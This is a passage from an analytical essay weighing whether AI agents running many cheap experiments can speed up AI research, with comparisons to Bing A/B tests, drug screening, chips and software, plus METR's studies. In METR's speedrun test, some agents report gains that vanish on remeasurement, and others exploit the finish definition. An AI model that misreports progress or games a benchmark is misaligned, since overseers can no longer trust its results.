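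The usual remedy is to test the winners again. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave 19 of the original 24 real winners and only two or three false ones. But labs also want to know whether a gain holds at larger scale, so retesting takes more compute per idea. If each first-round run takes 300 GPU-hours, like the standard SmolLM3 ablation, testing 1,000 ideas takes 300,000 GPU-hours. Retesting the 72 winners with ten times the compute per run takes another 216,000.

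Retesting costs much more at frontier scale. An experiment 1% the size of GPT-4.5's final training run costs about $4 million, so retesting 72 apparent winners would cost almost $290 million. Testing ten times as many ideas would produce 725 apparent winners, and retesting them all would cost $2.9 billion, nearly two thirds of OpenAI's estimated experiment budget for 2024.

A lab can avoid the extra large retests by requiring a higher score before it retests an idea. If it tests 10,000 ideas but has the computing power for only 72 large retests, it should retest the 72 ideas with the highest scores. If the noise is normally distributed and all helpful ideas help equally, about 67 of those 72 will be helpful. That is 2.8 times the 24 it would have found by testing 1,000 ideas with the same number of large runs. So many more small experiments can be worth running even if near-frontier computing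 power doesn't grow.

This calculation assumes that the results of small experiments differ from those of large ones only by chance. If a change consistently improves small models but not large ones, it will pass even the strictest test at small scale, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem. The experience of other fields suggests that the difference between random and systematic error matters a great deal.

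### Online experiments at Bing

Internet companies can run experiments very cheaply. In an A/B test, a company shows each of two versions of its product to a randomly chosen group of users and compares what the groups do. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* describes a system at Microsoft's search engine Bing that runs hundreds of these tests at once, each with millions of users.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, asked how a company should divide a limited number of users among tests of its ideas. It could run a few large tests, which detect small effects, or many small ones, which detect only large effects. The better choice depends on the tails of the distribution of effects, meaning how often an idea's effect is extreme. If the tails are thin, a very small test almost never changes the decision the company would have made without it, so it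 is worth almost nothing. If they are fat enough, most of the value is in a few ideas so good that even a small test reveals them.

The dividing line is a tail exponent (α) of 3. Below it, the company should test every idea, and when users are scarce it should give each idea the same number of users. *A/B Testing*, their 2018 draft, shows that the value of an additional user in a small test is proportional to n^((α−3)/2), where n is the number of users. The value of the whole test therefore grows as n^((α−1)/2), so γ, the power in the last section that measures how quickly an experiment loses value as it shrinks, equals (α−1)/2. Ten small tests are worth more than one large test exactly when α is below 3.

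Azevedo and colleagues estimated the exponent from 1,466 tests at Bing. On average, each test included 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The middle half of the measured effects lay within a range of 0.036%, but the largest was 1.5%. A gain of 1% is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Microsoft.

The draft put the exponent at 1.15, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used about 1.31, both far below 3. The newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the study as finding that the best 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of the gains.

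With tails this fat, a test with 1 million users is worth 75% as much as one with 20 million. Bing could therefore run ten times as many tests on the same total number of users and get at least 7.5 times the total gain, if it had enough ideas of equal quality. Azevedo and colleagues themselves considered a smaller increase, calculating that testing 20% more ideas would raise the gain by about 17% (18% in the draft of their paper). Some of these extra ideas already existed. In one part of Bing, about 20% of finished ideas never reached an A/B test because they failed a preliminary check, although the check seemed to be a poor guide to how an idea would do online.

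Bing is a mature product. Most changes to it do little or cause harm, and its engineers are poor at predicting which ideas will work. A frontier lab tuning an established training recipe is in much the same position. In both fields, a faulty experiment can look like a great success. A change to Bing may appear to increase clicks only because it makes them easier to record, and an agent's change may appear to improve a model only because it lets the model see the answers. Azevedo and colleagues removed every test with signs of such a fault, because a few such results could have made the tails look fat.

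False winners do less harm at Bing, though. If adopting a change costs nothing, the best policy is to adopt any change that seems even slightly positive, at a p-value of 32%, which most scientists would reject. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the p-value should be below 1%. Mistakes do much more harm in a lab, where a bad change can spoil a final run or interact badly with other changes, so a lab should demand stronger evidence.

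The most important difference is that a small AI experiment usually uses a different model. A small test at Bing uses fewer people, but they are the same kind of people using the same product, so the result is only noisier. Even at Bing, small tests may not be best for two measures of long-term engagement, which engineers consider more important than the success of single searches. Their estimated exponents, 4.0 and 3.8, are above the cutoff, which favors large tests. These estimates are less certain, because long-term engagement hardly moves in a test lasting a week or two. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from Bing to newer products or other settings.

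### Drug discovery and the quality of proxies

In drug discovery, what a cheap test measures differs much more from the result that matters. A company can measure in a dish whether a molecule binds to a protein, but it wants to know whether the molecule will cure a patient. These cheap tests have multiplied. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing molecules against proteins tenfold.

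Jack Scannell and his co-authors found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had still halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Over sixty years, that is a decline by a factor of about 100.

Scannell and Bosley's explanation begins with *predictive validity*, the correlation ρ between a candidate's score in a cheap test and its true quality. It combines easily with the earlier arithmetic. If both quantities are normal, the expected true quality of the candidate with the highest score is

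ρ × (expected best of N).

The table gives this value in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Correlation ρ | 10 candidates | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect test) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

If a lab tests 1,000 candidates on a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, it can expect the top scorer's true quality to be 1.62 standard deviations above average. Testing ten times as many candidates raises this to 1.93, and improving the correlation to 0.6 with the original 1,000 raises it to 1.94. With a poor proxy, more tests help little. Testing 10,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.2 gives no better result than testing ten at 0.5.

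Scannell and Bosley's own model calculates something slightly different, the share of selected candidates that will succeed. They assume that good candidates are rare, one in a hundred in one version and one in 100,000 in another, and that a company that can screen ten times as many candidates can be ten times as selective. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of successes more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, even several orders of magnitude more screening barely increased that share. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in the correlation as noise but be impressed by a tenfold increase in throughput.

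Their model also applies to retesting. In one example, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. Using a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with the truth, researchers must screen 14 candidates to find each good one. If they use three successive tests that each have a 0.6 correlation with the truth and with one another, they must screen 70, and the candidates they select are still worse. Adding a second test can even make the selection less accurate if it correlates strongly with the first and only weakly with the truth. An AI lab takes this risk when it checks a result from a 1-billion-parameter model on a 2-billion-parameter one, because the two may share a bias.

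Poor proxies may not be the main cause of the decline in drug discovery. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the best disease models became redundant once they had led to good drugs, leaving researchers with diseases whose models predict badly. A reader's summary of the 2012 paper, *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), also lists stricter regulation and the need for each drug to improve on existing ones as causes. In a chapter for the OECD, Scannell says the causes are less clear than the decline itself. The record shows that output can fall despite enormous gains in the number of tests, but cheap screening may still have helped, since output might have fallen even faster without it.

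Two of these problems have counterparts in AI. A new training method has to beat a recipe that already contains years of improvements. And the best proxies may be for questions labs have largely settled, such as prediction error in pretraining, while new abilities have few cheap tests.

AI labs, however, have nothing like the years of clinical trials, and they can measure much more easily how well their proxies predict. Only a few drug candidates reach patients, so Scannell and Bosley expect that companies never directly measure most of the correlations they depend on. A lab can train models with each of 50 changes at two sizes and see whether both sizes rank the changes similarly. The large runs would be expensive, but the result would help the lab choose among thousands of small ones. If the correlation between small-run and large-run results is around 0.5, agents that raise it to 0.6 help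 as much as agents that run ten times as many experiments.

### Chips

Chip makers kept up their rate of progress, but doing so took rapidly growing research effort. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared this steady growth with the research effort behind it, which they measured as R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. By the 2010s, keeping up the same pace took more than 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s.

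A rough calculation shows that a sudden increase in effort can still bring large gains even as ideas become much harder to find. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each one made the next about 15% harder. If the speed of progress is proportional to effort divided by difficulty, ten times the effort makes progress ten times as fast at first. The advantage then shrinks with every doubling and is gone after about 17, but by then chips would have 130,000 times as many transistors.

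AI labs have also kept improving their models while their budgets and staff grew quickly, so progress may be getting harder there too, even if its pace is constant. But Bloom and his colleagues measured total research effort, not the number of experiments, and their study can't show what happens when small tests become easier to run while large ones don't. A new generation of chips also needs new factories, whereas a lab can use a better training method as soon as it has tested it.

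### Software

Software development is an example of agents speeding up one part of a longer process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It used records of which AI tools they had to compare developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete increased the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

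The effect was smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for lines of code in the same study, with the newest tools leading to 741% more lines but only 20% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

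They attribute the loss to steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. With equal weights on the two inputs in the formula from the last section, this value would limit the gain to 1.26 times, even with unlimited AI effort. A lab could face both this limit on replacing people with AI and the limit on replacing computing power with labour from the earlier table.

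The path from an experiment to a released model also has steps that still depend on people. If released improvements grew as slowly relative to experiments as releases did relative to commits, ten times as many experiments would produce roughly 1.8 times as many improvements. That extrapolates far beyond the data, in which commits less than tripled.

Labs have some advantages over ordinary developers. A program can often score a training change, so it needs less human judgement than an app. A lab also doesn't have to find new users for every improvement, because a better model reaches all its existing customers. The number of releases is also a poor measure of value, since one excellent release can be worth more than a hundred others. The figures for total use are harder to dismiss, because a few excellent new apps should have raised them. But people have limited time each day for apps, and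 training a model has no closely comparable limit.

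## What the record of AI research shows about experiments and progress

AI labs' own record provides a test of the fourth premise. But during the years the record covers, the labs bought more of nearly everything research needs, so it is hard to tell how much the experiments contributed.

### What labs put in and what they got

Researchers often measure the results of AI research by *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little compute a lab needs to train a model to a given level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a lab can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute it needed a year earlier.

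To compare this with what labs put in, Cunningham and colleagues combine all the inputs into a single quantity, research effort. Its growth rate is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. With a third of spending on staff, whose number has grown two- to threefold a year, and two thirds on computing, which has grown about 3.3-fold, the calculation is

⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10 ≈ ln 3,

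so research effort roughly triples every year.

Let A be efficiency and R research effort, and let g_A and g_R be their growth rates. A common model of research is

g_A = R^λ · A^(−β).

Here λ describes how much more effort speeds up progress at once, and β how much harder each gain makes the next one. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel, so λ · g_R = β · g_A and

g_A / g_R = λ / β.

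This ratio, the *return to research*, is the percentage by which efficiency ends up higher if effort stays 1% above its previous path. The two growth rates are enough to calculate it, without separate estimates of λ and β.

Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, and the return varies with them. The table assumes that effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research |
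|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole training process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole training process, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1, which means that each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of research effort. In the chip industry, each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. The comparison is loose, because doubling the number of transistors and halving training compute are different achievements, but it suggests that AI labs have had to increase their research effort much more than chipmakers did for each doubling.

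With a return of 1, ten times the effort would eventually make a lab ten times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, a gain that normally takes 2.1 years. Progress would then slow to its earlier pace.

Increasing labour alone tenfold would bring less progress. If labour has an elasticity of one third, as the spending figures suggested, research effort would rise by a factor of 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15, and the lab would end up about eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A larger lead would require labour to keep growing faster than before, which could happen if better models are also better researchers.

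### Why growth rates can't isolate experiments

The return to research covers all inputs together. Suppose one economist thinks experiments account for nine tenths of research effort and another thinks one tenth. If every input triples each year, both will calculate that effort tripled and the return is 1. To find out who is right, they would need data from a period in which the number of experiments grew much faster or slower than everything else, and no lab has published figures for such a period.

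Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it from the improvement in models that growth in training compute doesn't explain. That improvement includes gains from better training data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Labs find good ways to filter text by running experiments, but they can also buy example answers and practice tasks from specialists, and these estimates include the gains from both in algorithmic progress.

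Larger training runs are another part of the explanation, because some methods help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. As soon as A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab trains a larger model. If AI research worked like this, agents could run any number of small experiments and soon find nothing more that improved a model of fixed size.

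But labs may have found methods that suit large models because they kept training larger ones. A lab that couldn't train larger models would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, and it could test them with little compute. Past efficiency gains don't show how much such a search would find, since frontier labs have had little reason to try it.

### The argument from larger training runs

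According to one argument, near-frontier experiments can't be a strict limit on progress, because training runs have grown faster than computing capacity. The size of these experiments is relative to the largest final training run, so they grow at the same rate as training runs. The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could run falls by 27% a year, to about a fifth of its original level after five years. Progress should have slowed if it depended on that number, but there is no clear sign that it did.

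However, a single lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's total. Suppose a lab spends $1 million on its largest training run and $5 million on experiments, enough for 500 experiments at 1% of the size of that run. If it later spends $100 million on its largest run and $500 million on experiments, it can still afford 500 at 1% of the new run's size. Labs raised their budgets enormously over this period, so each may have kept its number of near-frontier experiments constant even as the number the world's chips could run fell.

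OpenAI's recent budgets are consistent with the reply. The number of near-frontier experiments it could afford nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, because its R&D budget grew and its largest final run apparently didn't. There are no comparable figures for earlier years. Final runs may once have taken a much smaller share of a lab's computing power, in which case the number of near-frontier experiments per lab did fall.

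The argument is stronger for the field as a whole. Fewer organisations can now afford experiments near the frontier, and these organisations share less of what they learn. If progress depended on how many such experiments the world ran and published, it should have slowed. Labs may have compensated by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would also make the extra small experiments that agents run more useful. A simpler explanation is that labs bought enough chips, and this history doesn't show which explanation is right.

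### People and agents on the same task

A controlled test can keep the task fixed and vary only the effort, which isn't possible with the field's historical record. In July 2026, METR published such a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants may change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

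METR first estimated the cost of progress made by people. Two leading contributors described six of their records, which together took about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. It settled on roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Before that, when contestants could still import known methods, a 1% improvement cost only about $200.

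The two contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas in three days, and only one worked, for a gain of 3.1%. One of the two told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had used only $3,000 to $4,000 of GPU time for all their records, often running one experiment at a time on a single GPU.

METR then gave six models the code from record 78, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPU time for experiments was about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

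METR summarises such results with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1%, and $120 if they needed only $1,000.

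More experiments didn't guarantee more progress. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of which combined the same few settings in different ways. Opus 4.8 tried dozens of settings after the last change it kept. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the two agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Some rejected changes only exploited how the competition defined the finish, for instance by ending training as soon as the model first reached the target.

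The test results may understate what agents can do. METR thinks its software used GPUs inefficiently, although better software would probably lower the cost more than it raised the final gain. The starting code already included some improvements made by agents, so fewer easy ones remained. METR also tested agents working alone, while a person using agents to test her own ideas might do better than either would alone. Labs now have stronger models than the six METR tested.

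The Muon optimiser is good evidence that an idea from this competition's small experiments can improve a very large model. It came from work on the NanoGPT code in October 2024 and immediately cut training time by 21%. A version of it was later used to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. But a person came up with Muon, and none of the agents found anything comparable.

### Why the easy gains run out

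Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach all of them. If apples below the robot's reach make up a share λ of the total (a different λ from the one in the growth model), the share left on the tree is

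λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on either reduces the first term, but only spending on people reduces the second.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents can find 40% of the improvements and that they find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do.

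| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

On a small budget, agents find far more improvements than people do, but people catch up at a budget of about 5, the expenditure horizon. Raising the agents' budget from 1 to 10 could pay for ten times as many experiments, but the agents would find only 1.6 times as many improvements. People would find more than six times as many with the same increase.

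The best plan in this model is to let agents find the improvements they can, then return to people. Each new generation of agents can find slightly harder improvements, so it brings a jump in progress. People then continue at their old rate from a more advanced starting point. Progress would speed up permanently only if new generations arrived quickly enough and each found many more improvements than the last.

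Cunningham and Shetty expect the share of improvements that agents can find to vary between parts of AI development. Agents can improve prompts and the software around a model by trying many cheap variations. Pretraining is harder for them because it takes longer and costs more to learn whether a change works at scale. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that, as of March 2026, an agent working unaided on a well-studied problem can contribute as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the same agent again wouldn't double this, since it would mostly look for the same improvements.

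The model leaves out several things that could make agents more valuable. A human discovery often creates new easy improvements. For example, a new optimiser may need new settings. Agents also help people find improvements by writing code and running tests for ideas the agents wouldn't have had. Staff at Anthropic say this help is still the main use of AI in research there, so the model may fit autoresearch better than it fits a frontier lab.

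### When progress would sustain itself

Better models could keep progress accelerating by speeding up research in a three-step loop. A more capable model increases research effort, more effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and better efficiency makes the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if capabilities grow faster and faster without more staff or training compute. This requires the product of the three steps' elasticities to be greater than 1.

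They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across models, ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more points, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that ten times the efficiency would have the same effect. With a return to research of 1, the condition is

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15,

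where ε is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The threshold is easy to check by following a single point around the loop. It would raise effort by 15%, which eventually raises efficiency by 15%, which adds 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1 point. Each point would therefore bring about another one.

For a rough estimate of the actual value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and multiplied their output by 4 at the end, as Anthropic's staff had estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. That gives

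ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% per point. One extra point then leads to another 0.56, which leads to 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The loop amplifies progress considerably but doesn't keep it accelerating.

The 9% figure is on the high side, because the fourfold estimate behind it is probably too high and measures people's output, which is only one part of research effort. If labour has an elasticity of one third, quadrupling labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point. The answers from researchers at OpenAI implied a 1.7-fold gain, which would give the same 3% even if all of it counted as research effort.

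Data on code are also hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A doubling over 16 points would be a gain of 4% per point.

The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the generous estimate would be enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. Cunningham and colleagues also had to leave out computing for research agents, whose share of spending is unknown but has risen fast. Research effort may therefore now be growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return unless efficiency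 also grew faster.

The strength of the loop can also change. An average over 16 points doesn't show any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In October 2026, Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If research effort also doubled, over fewer than 4.5 ECI points, the gain would exceed 15% per point. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

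In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about the strength of the loop. They conclude from past progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Both this conclusion and the 9% could be right, because the 9% describes a period in which people did most of the research. A shortage of compute for experiments could still weaken the loop later.

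### Has progress sped up in 2026?

If more automation brings faster progress, the rapid increase in agents' work during 2026 should eventually speed up improvement in the models. By Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score of any developer has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no obvious change in pace in 2026. Anthropic has been more cautious than polls of its employees might suggest, saying in its August risk report that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

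An unpublished version of that report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. That version also called a factor above two plausible. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 later estimated 1.7.

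The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

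The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

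These results are compatible with the steadier ECI trend. METR's figure of 1.9 includes unreleased Anthropic models, which Epoch AI's public scores don't cover. An individual lab can also improve faster than the frontier as a whole if it starts from behind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks that interpretation no longer holds once the internal models are included.

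The apple-picking model predicts jumps, so it matters whether progress jumped once or sped up. A single jump worth eleven months of progress would also make one year's progress look like 1.9 years' worth. The internal models are evidence against a single jump, but they finished training within about four months of each other, so they don't yet show a long period of faster progress.

### What caused the acceleration at Anthropic?

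METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain that share is. If the gains are additive, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in speed, and without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

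This fits earlier estimates of how much labour matters. With an elasticity of one third, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would speed up research by a factor of 1.6, and October's twelvefold gain by a factor of 2.3. METR's figure lies between them. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the polls are unreliable and the elasticity comes from rough spending data, but it suggests that a large increase in labour can bring a real but much smaller increase in progress.

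This doesn't show that additional experiments were responsible. METR's public findings don't include the number of experiments, and agents could also have helped by improving code, training data or the choice of experiments. Anthropic's spending on R&D computing also rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and part of the increase may have gone to more or larger experiments. Experiment compute could have had an effect even if training compute didn't grow faster.

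Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it didn't want other developers to use the information to speed up their work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised a separate analysis from Anthropic within weeks.

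METR also had reasons to doubt its figure. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look too impressive. The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily checked answers, which are the easiest for agents to optimise for. When Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's work in November, none met the standard it would set for an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the two models with the highest ECI scores, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, among the six.

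However, METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Delays between automation and results

An improvement found in an experiment affects benchmark results only after a lab has tested it at larger scale and trained a new model with it. Three of the unreleased models in METR's data finished training between July and October 2026. The experiments behind the first of these must have taken place earlier, when Claude led far fewer of Anthropic's research tasks. Even the October models may therefore show only part of the effect of Claude's larger role.

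The same delay makes it harder to attribute the start of the acceleration to AI. Scores began rising faster in late 2025, before Claude led much research, and METR thinks other causes probably contributed then. AI may still have helped by making people faster, but the autonomous work that spread in 2026 came too late to have started the acceleration.

Benchmarks can also miss improvements in the abilities a lab uses internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work, without a broad range of other skills. Such a model could considerably speed up the next round of research while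 barely changing the index.
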